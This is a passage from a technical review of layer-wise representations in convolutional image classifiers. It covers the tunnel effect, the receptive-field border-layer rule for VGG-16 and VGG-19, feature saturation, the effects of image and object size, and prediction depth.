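More training classes also weakened the tunnel, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. The number of images per class had a relatively small effect. Harun and colleagues therefore proposed a revised hypothesis in which the extractor grows with the diversity of the training images and can take up the whole network.

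The released VGG-16 was trained on 1,000 classes, with random crops and 224-pixel images, all of which should weaken the tunnel. Among eight networks trained on the full ImageNet, only two versions of ResNet-50 had tunnels, and both were weak. VGG wasn't one of the eight, but these results make it unsafe to assume that the released VGG-16 stops improving at conv3_3 because a CIFAR-10 version does.

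Harun and colleagues repeated the tunnel swap with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. This time, replacing the first tunnel with the second reduced accuracy on the first set from 64.0% to 37.6% at 32 pixels and from 74.4% to 54.3% at 224 pixels. Late layers can therefore learn a lot about particular classes. The result may differ from the VGG-19 result because of the architecture or the larger number of classes.

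### The receptive-field rule

Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, proposed a way to predict which layers will add nothing to accuracy before anyone trains the network. Their rule applies to networks that, like VGG, consist of a single sequence of layers. A layer stops contributing if the receptive field of its input is already wider than the image. They call the first such layer the *border layer*. If r is the receptive field of the layer's input and i is the width of the image, the border layer is the first layer for which

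r > i.

The reasoning is that a convolutional layer helps mainly by combining information from neighbouring positions, so once each position has access to an area as wide as the image, its neighbours can add little new information.

For VGG-16 with 32-pixel images, the input to conv3_3 has a receptive field of exactly 32 pixels, which still fits within the image. The input to conv4_1 comes from pool3, whose receptive field of 44 pixels is larger than the image, so conv4_1, the eighth convolutional layer, is the border layer. The same calculation gives later border layers for larger images.

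| Image width (pixels) | Border layer in VGG-16 | Field of that layer's input (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | conv4_1 | 44 |
| 64 | conv4_3 | 76 |
| 96 | conv5_1 | 100 |
| 128 | conv5_2 | 132 |
| 160 | conv5_3 | 164 |
| 224 | none | – |

For 224-pixel images, VGG-16 has no border layer, because the receptive field at the input to its convolutional layers is never wider than 164 pixels. VGG-19 has none either, since the receptive field at the input to its last convolutional layer is 220 pixels.

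Richter and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG networks with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet using 32-pixel images. Probe accuracy rose up to the border layer and then levelled off. When they replaced the border layer and everything after it with a simple classifier and retrained the CIFAR-10 networks ten times, average accuracy improved in every case. This is good evidence that the extra layers were unnecessary for these tasks, but the table's entries for larger images remain predictions for VGG.

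For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the rule agrees closely with the tunnel result. Probes reached 95% of the final accuracy at the seventh layer, and under the rule, the eighth layer is the first that should add nothing.

*Feature Space Saturation during Training* (Richter, Shenk and colleagues, 2021) also uses a measure that doesn't depend on class labels, called *saturation*. A layer's saturation is the number of directions that account for 99% of the variation in its responses, divided by its number of channels. A layer with 512 channels that needs 128 directions has a saturation of 25%. In VGG-16 with 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, saturation was low from the eighth layer onwards, where probe accuracy had also stopped rising.

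*Size Matters* offers an explanation for the low saturation, based on separate probes for each position in VGG-16's feature maps. In conv4_1, which has 4 × 4 positions at this image size, probes on the four central positions were already as accurate as the whole network, but those nearer the border were less accurate. In later layers, probes on the outer positions reached the same accuracy. These later layers therefore seem to spread class information that the central positions already contain, which makes the responses at different positions more alike.

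### Image size and object size

Enlarging an image changes which layers contribute to classification, even though it adds no detail. In the experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 84.6% at the original 32 pixels, 92.8% when images were enlarged to 224 pixels and 86.8% at 1,024 pixels. The last third of the network added little to probe accuracy at 32 pixels, while the first half added little at 1,024 pixels.

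*Size Matters* reports a similar comparison for VGG-16 on ImageNet, in which training on 32-pixel images gave only 15% of the accuracy reached with 224-pixel images. Shrinking the images to 32 pixels and enlarging them again to 224 raised the figure to 66%. The enlarged images were blurry, but their scale suited VGG-16's layers. Results from 32-pixel images may therefore reflect the mismatch between image scale and layers more than how VGG normally builds its representations.

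The size of the object seems to matter more than the size of the image. Placing 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images on a black background 160 pixels wide left the late layers idle, much as with the original images. Enlarging the picture itself to 160 pixels spread the processing over more layers.

This makes the rule harder to apply to ordinary photographs. If everything useful in a 224-pixel photograph lay within an object 100 pixels wide, then under the rule VGG-16's layers would be idle from conv5_2 onward. If the object filled the frame, no layer would be idle. A network trained on both kinds of photograph needs its late layers for the larger objects, and the background can also provide evidence about the class.

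### Why late layers stop improving accuracy

There is fairly good evidence that spare capacity is not the main cause of tunnels in VGG, although Masarczyk and colleagues suggested that tunnels form when a network is larger than its task requires. In *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces During Training*, Richter, Malihi and colleagues (2021) cut the filters in each layer of four VGG networks to an eighth. Probes on CIFAR-10 still improved very little after the original border layer, so the networks hadn't moved the work into their unused layers. When Masarczyk and colleagues reduced VGG-19 to a quarter of its normal width, the start of the tunnel moved only from layer 7 to layer 8.

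Harun and colleagues' pooling experiment also fits the receptive-field explanation. For VGGm-11, which has two convolutional layers per block, the rule puts the border at layer 7 with 32-pixel images. The researchers found tunnels starting at layer 7 in one example and layer 8 in another. Without the first two pooling layers, receptive fields grow more slowly, and the input to the last convolutional layer has a receptive field of exactly 32 pixels. The rule then predicts no idle layers, and in the published example the tunnel disappeared for all eight sets of new images.

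But receptive fields can't fully explain the tunnel. In fully connected networks, every unit has access to the whole image from the first layer, yet Masarczyk and colleagues found tunnels there too, starting at about the fourth layer regardless of the network's depth. The number of classes also affects VGG's tunnel without changing its receptive fields. And VGGm-17 had a tunnel at 224 pixels, where the rule predicts no idle convolutional layers.

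The results for ImageNet-100 at 32 pixels are harder to reconcile with the rule, which puts VGGm-17's border at layer 8. Probes for the training classes didn't reach 95% of the final accuracy until layer 14. Some of this late improvement could come from the probes, which had more inputs at layer 14 than at layer 8. According to the paper's appendix, Harun and colleagues reduced each feature map to 2 × 2 averages, which gives the probe 1,024 numbers at layer 8 and 2,048 at layer 14. Richter and colleagues' method favours the earlier layer instead, because it kept up to 4 × 4 averages, which would give 4,096 numbers at layer 8 but still only 2,048 at layer 14.

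### The depth at which individual images settle

An average over thousands of images can hide large differences between them. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured how many layers each image passes through before the network's answer stops changing. At every layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar responses and took a vote among their class labels. An image's *prediction depth* is the first layer at which the vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it in every later layer.

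| Image | Vote from raw pixels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Network's answer | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | 0 |
| Bird against blue sky | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane | 0 |
| Ostrich | horse | bird | horse | bird | bird | 3 |

The ostrich has a depth of 3 even though the vote at layer 1 was for the right class, because the vote changed again at layer 2. The bird in the sky has a depth of 0 although the network misclassifies it.

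The VGG-16 in this study had no hidden fully connected layers. Baldock and colleagues held votes on the raw pixels, after each of the 13 convolutional layers and after the softmax, so the depth could range from 0 to 14. They trained 25 copies on CIFAR-10 and averaged each test image's depth across them. No image had an average above 12, which corresponds to conv5_2. The network tended to learn low-depth images early in training, and its answers for them were more confident.

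A low prediction depth often means that visual primitives were enough to predict the answer, so it isn't evidence that semantic representations appear early. If raw pixels are enough to classify an image, the nearest-neighbor vote may depend on a blue background or a bright patch in the middle. Among CIFAR-10 birds in ResNet-18, small garden birds were the easiest, while the network confused birds in flight against a blue sky with airplanes.

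Baldock and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 after giving 40% of the training images random labels. From layer to layer, the neighbours of these images at first voted increasingly for the correct class, but in later layers the votes shifted towards the random label that the network had learned. A picture of a dog labelled "truck" would thus be grouped first with dogs and then with trucks. So late layers can organise images by their training labels even when those labels are wrong.

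The training method also affects the layer at which images of the same class come together. In one experiment, a VGG-16 network learned to distinguish horses from deer through standard training. Another learned the same task with a loss that doesn't reward confidence and very small updates, each calculated from all 4,096 training images. In the second network, images of the same class came together only in the last few layers, although the architecture, images and receptive fields were the same. The second network was also much less accurate, at 69.5% compared with 87.6%, so the late grouping may be a result of poor training rather than an equally good way to solve the task.

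Results for other datasets and networks suggest that these depths may not generalize. In Doimo's ImageNet-trained VGG-19, an image's neighbours came to share its class mostly near the end of the network. In ConvNeXt, the performance of Mahaut and Baroni's (2026) probes for individual classes rose and fell from layer to layer. In a network like that, prediction depth would record only the last change and miss an earlier layer where the prediction was already correct.

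### A point, a range or a changing mixture

In VGGm-17 at 32 pixels, transfer to new classes peaked at layer 9, while probes for the training classes reached the 95% threshold only at layer 14. These results contradict a transition at a single point. If one layer still represented visual primitives and the next represented categories, different criteria should agree on where the change happened, at least for the same network and images.

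A transition over a range of layers fits better, but the range still needs a criterion for where it begins and ends. Suppose that a probe's accuracy at successive layers is 20, 40, 60, 75, 85 and 90%. The probe first reaches half of its final accuracy at layer 3, 80% of it at layer 4 and 95% of it at layer 6. All three thresholds are valid, but none identifies a layer where something special happens. VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 is different because its curve flattens, but the bend only marks where readable category information stops increasing. Much of the increase must have happened in earlier layers.

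A gradual curve for a whole dataset could also hide abrupt changes in individual images. If one tenth of the images switched from the wrong class to the right one at each of ten layers, average accuracy would rise in a straight line. Prediction depth can't show whether this happens, because it records a single layer for each image, however gradually the evidence builds. Baldock and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 suggest that at least some changes are gradual. For easy CIFAR-10 images, most of the nearest neighbours belonged to the right class from the start, and that majority grew steadily through the network.

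The third possibility is that most layers contain both kinds of information and only the mixture changes. The unit counts support this for the scene-trained VGG-16. Conv5_3 matched the most object classes, but it also matched as many colours as conv5_1 and slightly more materials. Visual primitives were therefore still present where units for whole objects were most common. Reconstructions from the ImageNet-trained VGG-16 also show that block 5 preserves many details of the original photograph.

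In VGG networks that process photographs at 224 pixels, the evidence best fits a mixture of primitives and semantics that changes across layers. Textures are still prominent at conv4_1, concepts such as wheels on a road appear in block 4, and more units match whole objects towards the end of block 5. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 come closer to having a boundary, at conv3_3 or conv4_1, but it separates layers that make categories easier to read from layers that mostly compress them.
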